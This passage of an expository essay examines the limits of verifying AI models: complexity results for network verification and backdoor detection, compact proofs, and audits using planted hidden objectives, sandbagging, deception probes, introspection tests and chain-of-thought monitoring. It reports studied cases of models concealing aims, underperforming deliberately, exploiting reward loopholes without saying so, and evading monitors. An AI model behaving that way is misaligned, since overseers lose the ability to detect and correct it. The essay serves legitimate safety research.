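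A checker that could tell whether any given program ever prints a particular password could also tell whether any given program finishes. For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when Q finishes, so checking it would reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

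This argument depends on programs that may run forever. A language model takes a fixed number of steps per token, so if the length of its answers is limited, every run on a 100-token prompt finishes. The password question is therefore decidable, meaning that some algorithm is certain to answer it correctly in a finite time. Running every prompt is one such algorithm. In addition, Rice's theorem rules out only an algorithm that works for every program, and an evaluator may need to check just one.

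An agent that can keep notes indefinitely is closer to the programs in the theorem, but its storage is also finite. Questions about its behaviour are therefore decidable in theory, though a one-terabyte disk can be in $2^{8 \times 10^{12}}$ different states. In these cases, the algorithm requires more computation than an observer can carry out.

### A puzzle inside a network

A ReLU neuron is on if its output is positive and off if its output is zero. If an observer fixes which neurons are on, the network only multiplies and adds, and standard software can quickly find out whether any input with that pattern breaks a given rule. But $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ patterns, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300.

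In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues found a way to skip many of these patterns. Their program first ignores the on-off behaviour and works with the rest of the calculation. This often shows that a neuron is always on or always off for the inputs in question, so the program doesn't have to try both. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the method verified properties of 45 networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU neurons.

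No known method is fast for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if, whenever the answer is yes, someone can supply a solution that a computer can check quickly, as it can check a completed sudoku. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for all. "Fast" means that the time grows like $n^2$ or $n^3$, not like $2^n$, where $n$ is the size of the input. Most experts believe no NP-complete problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved it.

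According to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026), Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that the ReLU problem is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange proved it in 2021. The 2026 paper shows that the problem is still NP-complete when a network stores its numbers with fixed, limited precision, as real networks do.

The proof works by hiding a logic puzzle in a network. Suppose one line of the puzzle is "A or B or not C", and the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 for true and 0 for false. Let $s = a + b + (1 - c)$, which counts how many of the three parts are true. Then

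$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$$

is 0 if none is true and 1 otherwise. A network that adds up such terms for 500 lines outputs 500 only if one assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the network's output ever reaches 500 could therefore quickly solve the puzzle. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, builds a network of this kind with extra neurons, so that inputs between 0 and 1 can't score higher than whole ones.

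A rule violation is easier to confirm than the absence of one. Anyone who finds an input that breaks the rule can show it to a regulator, who can confirm the violation by running the model once. There is no comparable evidence that a model never breaks the rule, which is what developers usually want to claim.

Detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network give an attacker's chosen output, is harder still. An observer has to search through the possible triggers, and confirming that a single candidate works on every input is already as hard as the problem above. Wurm proves that for triggers built from a fixed list of values, backdoor detection belongs to a harder class of problems than certifying robustness (proving that small changes to an input won't change the output). Wurm also credits Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir with showing that, under standard cryptographic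 assumptions, some hidden behaviours can't be found by any efficient inspection, even of the weights.

### Searching for circuits

Checking even a single input can require too large a search. Suppose an observer wants to know whether some set of twelve neurons out of a thousand is enough to produce a model's answer. There are about $2 \times 10^{27}$ such sets, and testing a billion per second would take about 60 billion years. He et al. avoided this problem by working with pairs of attention heads, since 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs.

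In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a better search algorithm could help. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are stacked layers of neurons that also form part of most language models. Deciding whether a network has a circuit of a given size that reproduces its output on one input is NP-complete. Finding a circuit remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

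If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem becomes harder, in the same complexity class as Wurm's backdoor detection. The researchers think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail elsewhere. Counting the circuits that work is harder than finding one, so making complete lists for a large network, as Méloux and colleagues did for tiny ones, is unlikely to be feasible.

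Other searches take little computation. An observer with one set of prompts from tests and another from real use can find every neuron whose activation is above some threshold for all the test prompts and below it for all the real ones. She only has to run the model on each prompt and compare the activations. The results may show signs that the model represents whether it is being tested, although a neuron that meets the condition may respond differently to new prompts.

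She can also quickly find a circuit that reproduces one answer and contains at least one neuron the circuit needs to do so. She deletes neurons one by one until the answer changes, then puts the last one back. For a thousand neurons, this takes at most a thousand runs. The remaining circuit may be much larger than necessary, because she knows only that it needs the last neuron. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that one popular automated method for finding circuits works as well as it does because it solves this easier problem.

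### Who checks the checker?

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues more broadly that additional checking makes a result more probable but never certain, regardless of how much computation the check requires. A program that checks a proof may contain a mistake, so it must be checked too, but the person or program checking it may also be wrong, and so on without end. One of his illustrations is the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

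The argument is correct, but an outsider can accept a claim without being certain of it, as with Carnap's sheet of paper. If three independent checkers each miss an error one time in a hundred, all three will miss it one time in a million. A more serious worry is that the checkers may not be independent, for example because they all use the same faulty software or rely on records from the same developer.

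*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no system can be both fully general and verifiably safe from then on. Part of the argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A set of finitely many points with arrows between some of them is one such structure. The paper treats possible arrangements of hardware as finite structures and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them.

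The theorem is sound, but it implies little about a particular system. It rules out only a method that would settle every statement about all finite structures. People can still prove many such statements individually, for instance that any finite group of runners who finish a race without ties includes one who comes last. A regulator typically has one model, a known kind of hardware and a short list of safety requirements. Gumbau Mezquita himself grants that exhaustive search can decide whether any single fixed system is safe, though he adds that the search can be far too long.

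Gumbau Mezquita also uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program's next change to its own code will keep it safe. The result covers programs that can change themselves in almost any way, but a developer could allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness, though many people would accept that sacrifice.

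A program that checks proofs can be far simpler than the system that wrote them, and it would be enough to supervise any change that the system could prove safe. This makes it less convincing to argue that anything able to supervise a general AI must itself be a general AI, and would need a supervisor of its own.

### Are trained networks hard cases?

The hardness results describe the worst case, which *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) defines as the most resources a computation could need for an input of a given size. A hard problem can have many easy instances, and trained networks, which are not made to encode logic puzzles, might be among them. Reluplex verified some properties of the collision-avoidance networks, even though each network had about $2 \times 10^{90}$ conceivable patterns.

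*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives mathematical evidence that adding a little random noise to every weight does not make hard networks easy to verify. Their difficulty therefore does not seem to depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which the randomness of training would destroy. In networks that encode a suitable puzzle with at least 64 lines, the noise changes the correct answer less than once in 2,000 times. If a verifier were fast on average after such noise for every network, then every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm, which experts consider very unlikely.

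This rules out one reason for optimism, but Soltanalian explicitly doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard. Adolfi and colleagues think that some real networks may have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, though they say the evidence so far is against it. Existing search methods have had uneven results, which fits that view but could also mean that the methods are poor.

### Supplied proofs and checkable designs

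Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so an outsider who is given one can avoid the search. Zero-knowledge proofs that confirm which model produced an answer rely on the same difference in difficulty. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) suggest that regulators could ask developers for formal arguments about a model's internals. A computer could verify such an argument, even one too complicated for the developer's own staff to understand.

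A proof that a model never does something may be too long to check. Most experts think some true claims of this kind have no short proof. Yampolskiy mentions a computer-generated mathematical proof that took up 200 terabytes, and a checker has to read all of it.

Wasil and colleagues also point out that before anything can be proved, someone has to find a precise statement that would be evidence of safety if it were true. "The output never contains this password" is precise, but "the model never represents a user as a tester" is not, because there is no agreed formula for when a pattern of activations represents something. Wasil and colleagues say efforts to state a model's beliefs formally are at an extremely early stage.

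Developers can also design systems so that the important claims are easy to check, often by making claims about the model's internal states unnecessary. For example, a short program could read every answer before it leaves the server and block any that contains the password. An inspector can verify this program without understanding the model. But the model could still get the password past the filter by spelling it backwards, and the filter provides no evidence about what the model represents or aims at.

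### What proofs about models have achieved

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used an explanation of a network's procedure to shorten a proof about its behaviour. They trained 151 small language models to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one attention layer and 8,320 weights. There are $64^4 \approx 16.8$ million possible inputs, so the researchers could also run the models on every input and compare their proofs with the models' true accuracy.

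The models' attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the number with the most weight. A proof can rely on this explanation of how the models work instead of checking all the inputs, but it has to assume that any part of the network the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. The researchers devised 102 ways of writing such a proof, three of which show how the length of a proof affects what it can guarantee.

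| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely more heavily on the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. This is strong evidence that the explanation captures something real about these networks, since a wrong explanation would not have supported such a tight guarantee. The proof that takes the least computation guarantees a much lower accuracy, because the researchers' understanding doesn't match the network exactly.

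Gross and colleagues found that these mismatches are the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. Suppose ten parts of a network each contain a little unexplained noise that could lower accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. Most of the noise may cancel out in practice, but a proof that can't rule out the worst combination has to subtract all 80 points from the accuracy it guarantees. As the number of layers grows, such a proof soon guarantees nothing.

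Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to further work on compact proofs from 2024 and 2025, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees. This work is still far from applying to commercial models. Llama 4 Maverick has about 48 million times as many weights as the models in the 2024 experiment, and those models' task, naming the largest number, is far easier to state precisely than most claims people want to verify about a chatbot.

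### Infeasible or impossible?

The amount of computation a check requires can be more than a practical limit. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson argues that philosophers shouldn't leave questions about computing time to engineers. Whether a calculation takes ten seconds or twenty doesn't matter to philosophy, but the gaps that complexity theorists study are so large that he regards them as differences in kind. He compares them to the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

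More money and better equipment can gradually overcome practical limits, but they barely help with infeasible checks. An observer who tests prompts one by one needs 100,000 times as many computers to cover prompts one token longer. If she has to try every on-off pattern in a network, doubling the world's computing power lets her handle one more neuron.

But infeasible checks also differ from in-principle limits, because an infeasible check can succeed by luck. A user who happened to type the right 100 tokens would refute the developer's password claim in seconds, whereas no observation could decide between two explanations of a network that fit every possible observation equally well. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) also distinguishes the two. It lists Rice's theorem among the limits of deduction and puts intractability, which it traces to physical limits on memory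 and computing power, in a separate class.

Computational limits on checking usually rest on the unproved belief that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. They also apply to the general problem, so the particular network an observer wants to check may be easier. A developer that calls a check infeasible may mean only that its staff haven't found a fast way to do it.

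## Testing the instruments on facts planted in advance

Researchers can test an instrument for reading a model's internal states much as a laboratory checks its scales by weighing something of known weight. They train or alter a model so that they know some fact about its internals in advance, which serves as the ground truth. They then give the model to investigators who don't know the fact and count how often the instrument leads the investigators to it.

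The test also needs controls. Some models should lack the planted fact, to show how often the instrument detects something that isn't there. Testers should also look for the fact by asking ordinary questions without the instrument, because the instrument adds nothing if it only reveals what those questions would.

### Hidden objectives

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which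 suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a set of habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

Four teams who knew none of this then searched the model for anything worrying. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and didn't find it. This supports giving auditors broad access, but it doesn't show that the three teams succeeded because they had the weights, since the fourth team also lacked the training data.

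Auditors did worse in a test at the UK AI Security Institute, which Jordan Taylor and colleagues describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team couldn't reliably tell which. Prompting didn't expose the underperforming models because they imitated weaker ones convincingly. Further training restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had deliberately underperformed.

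Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and 56 models as its targets. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in four models. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Two of the four models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, the researchers used a milder method to train one model not to confess and a harsher method to train the other.

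The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts on each target with each set of tools. It gave ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
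| Forcing the target's opening words, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the weights, which seems to support Cen and Alur's doubt that auditors usually need full access. But an ordinary chat window isn't enough to run these tools, because the provider has to let the auditor control the exact text that the model receives.

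White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. For one of these models, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with a sparse autoencoder. On models with the harsher training, white-box tools lowered the average success rate by three or four percentage points.

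The investigator agents caused some of these failures. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents didn't follow up on this good clue and kept asking general questions about code. Steering towards honesty caused a different problem, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agents then investigated those faults.

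AuditBench measures how well an investigator agent identifies a target model's hidden behaviour. Every target had one, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. An agent that must produce ten guesses will always do so.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer instrument, the method Anthropic uses to translate activations into English. It reports that in a similar test, auditing agents with these translations beat the baselines on a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. That removes one doubt about the 2025 audit, because here the training data can't have supplied the answer.

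### When real cases are rare

Suppose an instrument is meant to flag conversations that a model represents as tests. It flags 95% of these conversations and 5% of the others. If researchers try it on a collection in which the model represents half the conversations as tests, 95% of its flags are correct.

Now suppose a developer runs it on 10,000 conversations with ordinary users, of which 1% are real cases. There are 100 real cases, and it catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

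$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 16\%.$$

The instrument works as well as before, but it has many more chances to be wrong. Its alarms are still useful for choosing which conversations to examine, since a flagged conversation is sixteen times as likely as average to be a real case. But anyone who treated each alarm as a finding would be wrong five times out of six.

The same arithmetic applies to published instruments. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built a probe that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in their test sets when they set it to flag 1% of unrelated chat. If 1% of answers in real use were deceptive, and the probe caught 95% of them and flagged 1% of the rest, about half its alarms would be correct. They concluded that such probes were promising but not yet a robust defence.

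For nine alarms in ten to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a thousand. To show a rate that low with the usual 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 clean cases with no false alarms.

The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that the translated activations mention an evaluation in under 1% of real conversations. If the method produces a false mention in even one conversation in 200, false mentions could account for much of that figure.

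### Whether the words describe the activations

Tools that put activations into words usually feed the activations of one model, the target, into a second language model, the verbaliser, which describes them or answers questions about them. The verbaliser has its own knowledge of the world, so it can answer correctly without getting any information about the target.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines two such tools, LIT and Patchscopes. In a standard test, the target reads a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. With Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, LIT averaged 64% over six kinds of question and Patchscopes 38%. The researchers also gave an ordinary copy of Llama the text and the question, without the activations,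 and it scored 64% too. With Ministral-8B, the model given only the text and question scored higher than both tools.

They also trained a model to reconstruct the target's input from its activations. When it had the activations for every token, it reconstructed the input well enough that answers based on the reconstructions matched LIT's accuracy on most kinds of question. A verbaliser may therefore be recovering the input and answering from that.

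For a harder test, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of fictional people. In the first version, details such as nationality and favourite food fitted the person's name, and LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the names, its accuracy fell to 3%. When both the names and the details were entirely made up, the two tools scored zero on every question, although the researchers had confirmed that the target models had learned the answers.

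A score of zero might only mean that the activations given to the tools didn't contain the facts. The researchers therefore also tried the reverse, training the verbaliser but not the target on the invented facts. A tool that reported what the target had learned should then have failed. Instead, LIT gave the planted answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, and Patchscopes did so 24% to 50% of the time. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. But the scores were about as high as when both models had been trained on the facts, so they depended mostly on the verbaliser's training.

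These experiments used fairly small models and older tools, so they don't show that Anthropic's translations fail in the same way. In Anthropic's method, a second network has to rebuild the activations from the English text, which penalises some invented details. But if the activations contain most of the input, a description of the input may be enough to rebuild much of them.

An evaluator who reads "this is an evaluation" in a translation could run the same control by showing the translating model the conversation without the activations and asking whether it looks like a test. If the answer is yes, the translation is weak evidence that the target represented the conversation as a test.

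### Asking the model about an injected concept

Researchers can also plant a fact directly in the activations while a model is running, then ask the model about it. As in the steering experiments, they find a direction $v_c$ for a concept such as bread and add a multiple of it to the activations $h$ at some layer, giving $h + \alpha v_c$.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models could detect thoughts he had planted. He told them that he might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. It almost never claimed to notice anything when he had injected nothing.

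An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tests this on Llama-3.1-8B with control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and concludes that a general shift towards "yes" makes the usual test unreliable for small models. The paper leaves open whether larger models such as Claude have the same problem.

Other experiments suggest that some models do more than say yes when asked about an injection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. The researchers stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model could detect only the traces it had left. The injection shifted answers about itself more than answers to unrelated control questions. The model's answers carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept was injected, roughly enough to cut the number of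 candidates to a third. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that open models detected injections at moderate rates with no false positives, and found evidence that a simple link between the injected direction and the word "yes" couldn't explain these results.

Detecting that something has changed is different from identifying what it is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) scores detection and identification separately for 821 concepts and concludes that introspection is content-agnostic. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that the two rely on largely distinct mechanisms, with identification happening in later layers. Detection rates need careful reading because strong injections often garble the output, and the 821-concept study excludes garbled answers from its rates.

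*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, lack this ability, and that it develops in later training. A developer's training choices therefore affect how well a model can report its own states, which matters to an outsider who wants to use those reports to check the developer.

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it thought she was testing it, and such self-reports catch one real case in five and never give a false alarm. A yes would settle the question, but a no would lower an initial probability of 50% only to about 44%.

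### What a model is ready to say

Anthropic's latest work offers an explanation of why a model can report some of its internal states and not others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce an instrument called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would alter the final layer, at the current token $t$ and every later token $t'$, averaged over a thousand texts:

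$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in this list before the model answered. When they swapped the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

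They then split each concept's activation pattern into a part built from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder at equal strength did so in 5%. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the model also uses these representations, which it can put into words, for deliberate reasoning. They also claim that the representations resemble the "global workspace" from a neuroscience theory, a small selection of the brain's contents that many processes can use. According to Anthropic, a model that couldn't use them still spoke fluently but lost its higher-order abilities. The researchers take no position on subjective experience.

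If this is right, much of what a model uses appears in neither the lens nor the model's own reports. In one experiment, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when it was asked when the events happened. A model might similarly respond to signs of a test without "test" appearing in the lens.

The researchers also tested the lens on planted facts. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. They describe the lens as imperfect, partly because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

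Anthropic published comments from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which repeated some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on the model's reports, and the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, which he thinks could be due to his group's mistakes or a less capable model. He is convinced that the lens finds a kind of working memory, but he expects many false positives. He would use it to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour and other methods to confirm them.

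### Hints in a multiple-choice test

Reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, takes no special tools, but the text may omit what determined the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a model the same question twice, the second time with a planted hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

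Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in environments with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in most environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

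A model can easily use a hint that names the answer without mentioning it. But if a task is too hard to do without writing down intermediate steps, leaving them out would make the model fail. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models could hide their intentions in such tasks only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor.

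*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, examined monitorability, meaning how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can predict what the model does. Most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was generally more revealing. Reinforcement learning, at the scale developers then used, had not made monitoring materially worse. The researchers also trained simple models to obscure their reasoning, and their tests detected this planted fault.

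These results concern models from 2025. Nanda expects this kind of monitoring to stop working eventually, because larger models can do more reasoning in a single pass through their layers, without writing it down.

If a model's reasoning includes the words "this may be a test", an outsider has fairly good evidence that the model considered the possibility. The experiments with hints suggest that the absence of such words is only weak evidence that it didn't, at least when the model can recognise a test without working it out in writing.

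### Whether planted facts resemble learned ones

The main objection to all these tests is that an instrument may find planted facts more easily than facts a model learned in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing work by Julian Minder and colleagues which shows that training on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. Nanda adds that such training can make a model think about that subject all the time. An aim that developed gradually over months of varied training might be spread more thinly through the activations. An injected concept is even more artificial than a planted fact, because nothing in the conversation prompted it.

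The size of this effect is unknown, but AuditBench shows that the method of planting matters. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of targets and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The rate for an aim that nobody planted could lie between these figures or well below them.

Physicists had a similar dispute over gravitational waves. Around 1970, Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built their own bars and found nothing. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that they were caught in a circle he called the experimenters' regress. To know whether a detector worked, they needed to know whether it gave the right result, but they could learn the right result only from a detector that worked.

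Weber's critics tried to settle the dispute by calibration. They sent electrical pulses of known strength into the bars and found that their method of analysis detected the pulses better than his. Weber replied that real gravitational waves might not resemble the pulses. Collins argued that calibration always relies on the assumption that the planted signal is enough like the real one, and tests with planted objectives rely on the same assumption.

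The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin answered in 1994 that the critics hadn't relied on calibration alone. They had also analysed their own data by Weber's method and still found no waves. The regress shows that no single check is conclusive, but a claim that fails several different checks can become very hard to defend.

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how the same difficulty arose earlier with thermometers. Checking that mercury expands evenly as it warms requires knowing the true temperature, which requires a thermometer one already trusts. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely, so he preferred those. Chang describes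 a long process in which people started with the feeling of hot and cold, built instruments that mostly matched it, and then used the instruments to correct the feeling.

Retraining a sparse autoencoder to see whether a feature reappears is a test like Regnault's. An evaluator can test a probe for evaluation awareness in the same way, by building several versions from different sets of prompts and comparing their scores on the same conversation. Agreement wouldn't prove that the probe detects evaluation awareness, because all the versions could be detecting the style of benchmark questions.

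She should also test the instrument where there is nothing to find. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatic methods for labelling features and scoring those labels gave high scores even on random structure.

Agreement between different kinds of instrument is stronger evidence. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that biologists see the same small bodies in blood cells with microscopes that use quite different physical processes. It would be an absurd coincidence, he argued, if all of them produced the same illusion. Suppose that, in the base-rate example, a second instrument has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent. Of the 590 conversations that the first one flagged, the second also flags about 90 of the 95 real cases and 25 of the 495 others. About 78% of the conversations flagged by both are then real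 cases, up from 16% with the first instrument only. If the second instrument makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 16%.

It is therefore worth checking whether the methods are independent, and independent methods are hard to find for language models. Nanda notes that the J-lens and Anthropic's activation translations tend to agree about evaluation awareness, but he expects some agreement anyway because both rely on how the model's activations relate to words. He thinks each somewhat corroborates the other. He gives more weight to a result on mental arithmetic, where directions found by averaging differences in activations worked in the same layers as the lens.

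### Can these instruments rule out deception?

People who want to read a model's internals often argue that a deceptive model could say whatever its developers want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its own thoughts. Nanda used to accept this as a reason to expect highly reliable safeguards from interpretability. In 2025 he argued that people who reason this way hold interpretability and behavioural tests to different standards. Behavioural tests have deep flaws, but so do tools for reading internals, which make errors and have to untangle many concepts stored in the same neurons. Proving that something is absent is especially hard, since a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. He concluded that neither approach was likely to be highly reliable for systems far more capable than people, and that developers should combine many imperfect methods.

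If researchers could explain 99.9% of a network, they could run only the explained part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. They would then not have to prove that nothing is hidden there, but current explanations fall far short even for small parts of models. Nanda also doubts that a 99.9% explanation would be as complete as it sounds, because many rules that look harmless individually could combine into something harmful.

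Another answer is that developers might only need to know whether deception is becoming more or less common from one model to the next, without finding every deceptive mechanism. An instrument with known and stable error rates could measure that even if many of its individual alarms were wrong. But the error rates may change with a new model, so researchers would have to plant facts in each one and test the instrument again.

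A third reply is that developers work hard to make a model's answers sound friendly and honest but do much less to shape its activations, so the activations may be less distorted by training. This is plausible for now, and it is a reason to value internal evidence even when tests show it is no more accurate than good questioning. But developers can also train a model in ways that change the readings. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens during uninterrupted work. The model's behaviour also improved, and mostly reverted when the researchers removed those representations, so in this case the words reflected a real change. An outsider who sees "honest" in a commercial model's readings would need to know whether its developer had trained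 the model with that instrument in mind.

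## Facts that no observer could confirm

An observer could be unable to settle some claims about a model even with every weight and activation, unlimited computation and well-tested instruments. The simplest examples are claims about the past.

### After the records are gone

Suppose a developer deletes the hidden instructions and hidden reasoning from a chatbot conversation but keeps the visible messages and the model's weights. Before the deletion, someone with access could have computed whether a particular neuron in the twentieth layer had a positive activation when the model finished its answer. Afterward nobody can, because many different hidden texts fit what remains, and they lead to different activations.

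Unlimited computation would help somewhat. An observer could run the model on every possible hidden text up to some length and calculate how likely each one was to produce the visible answer. If she also estimated which instructions developers tend to write, she might conclude that the neuron was positive with 97% probability. But she couldn't reach 100% by calculating more if some of the texts that could have produced the answer make the neuron negative. Moore's machine A is a small example of the same limit, since two of its starting states lead to the same next state, and nothing afterward shows which one it started in.

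Whether a lost record creates an in-principle limit depends on what "full access" includes. A deleted file may leave traces on a disk, and recovering them is a practical problem. In classical physics, someone who knew the position and velocity of every particle could calculate backwards to the state of the server in June. But some of the server's heat has left the Earth as infrared light, which nobody can overtake, so the evidence may still exist where no observer could collect it. Developers can prevent this by keeping the text, but they have to decide to keep it before anyone asks the question.

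Deleting a log also makes some "what if" questions impossible to answer. Joshi and colleagues regard claims about what a model would have done on a particular occasion, if some activation had been different, as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. An observer can rerun a model's conversation with that activation changed, which can't be done with people or historical events, but only if someone kept the complete text.

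The neuron had some value in June, even if nobody can now find out what it was. It is less clear that there is always a fact about what a model represents.

### Translating a network

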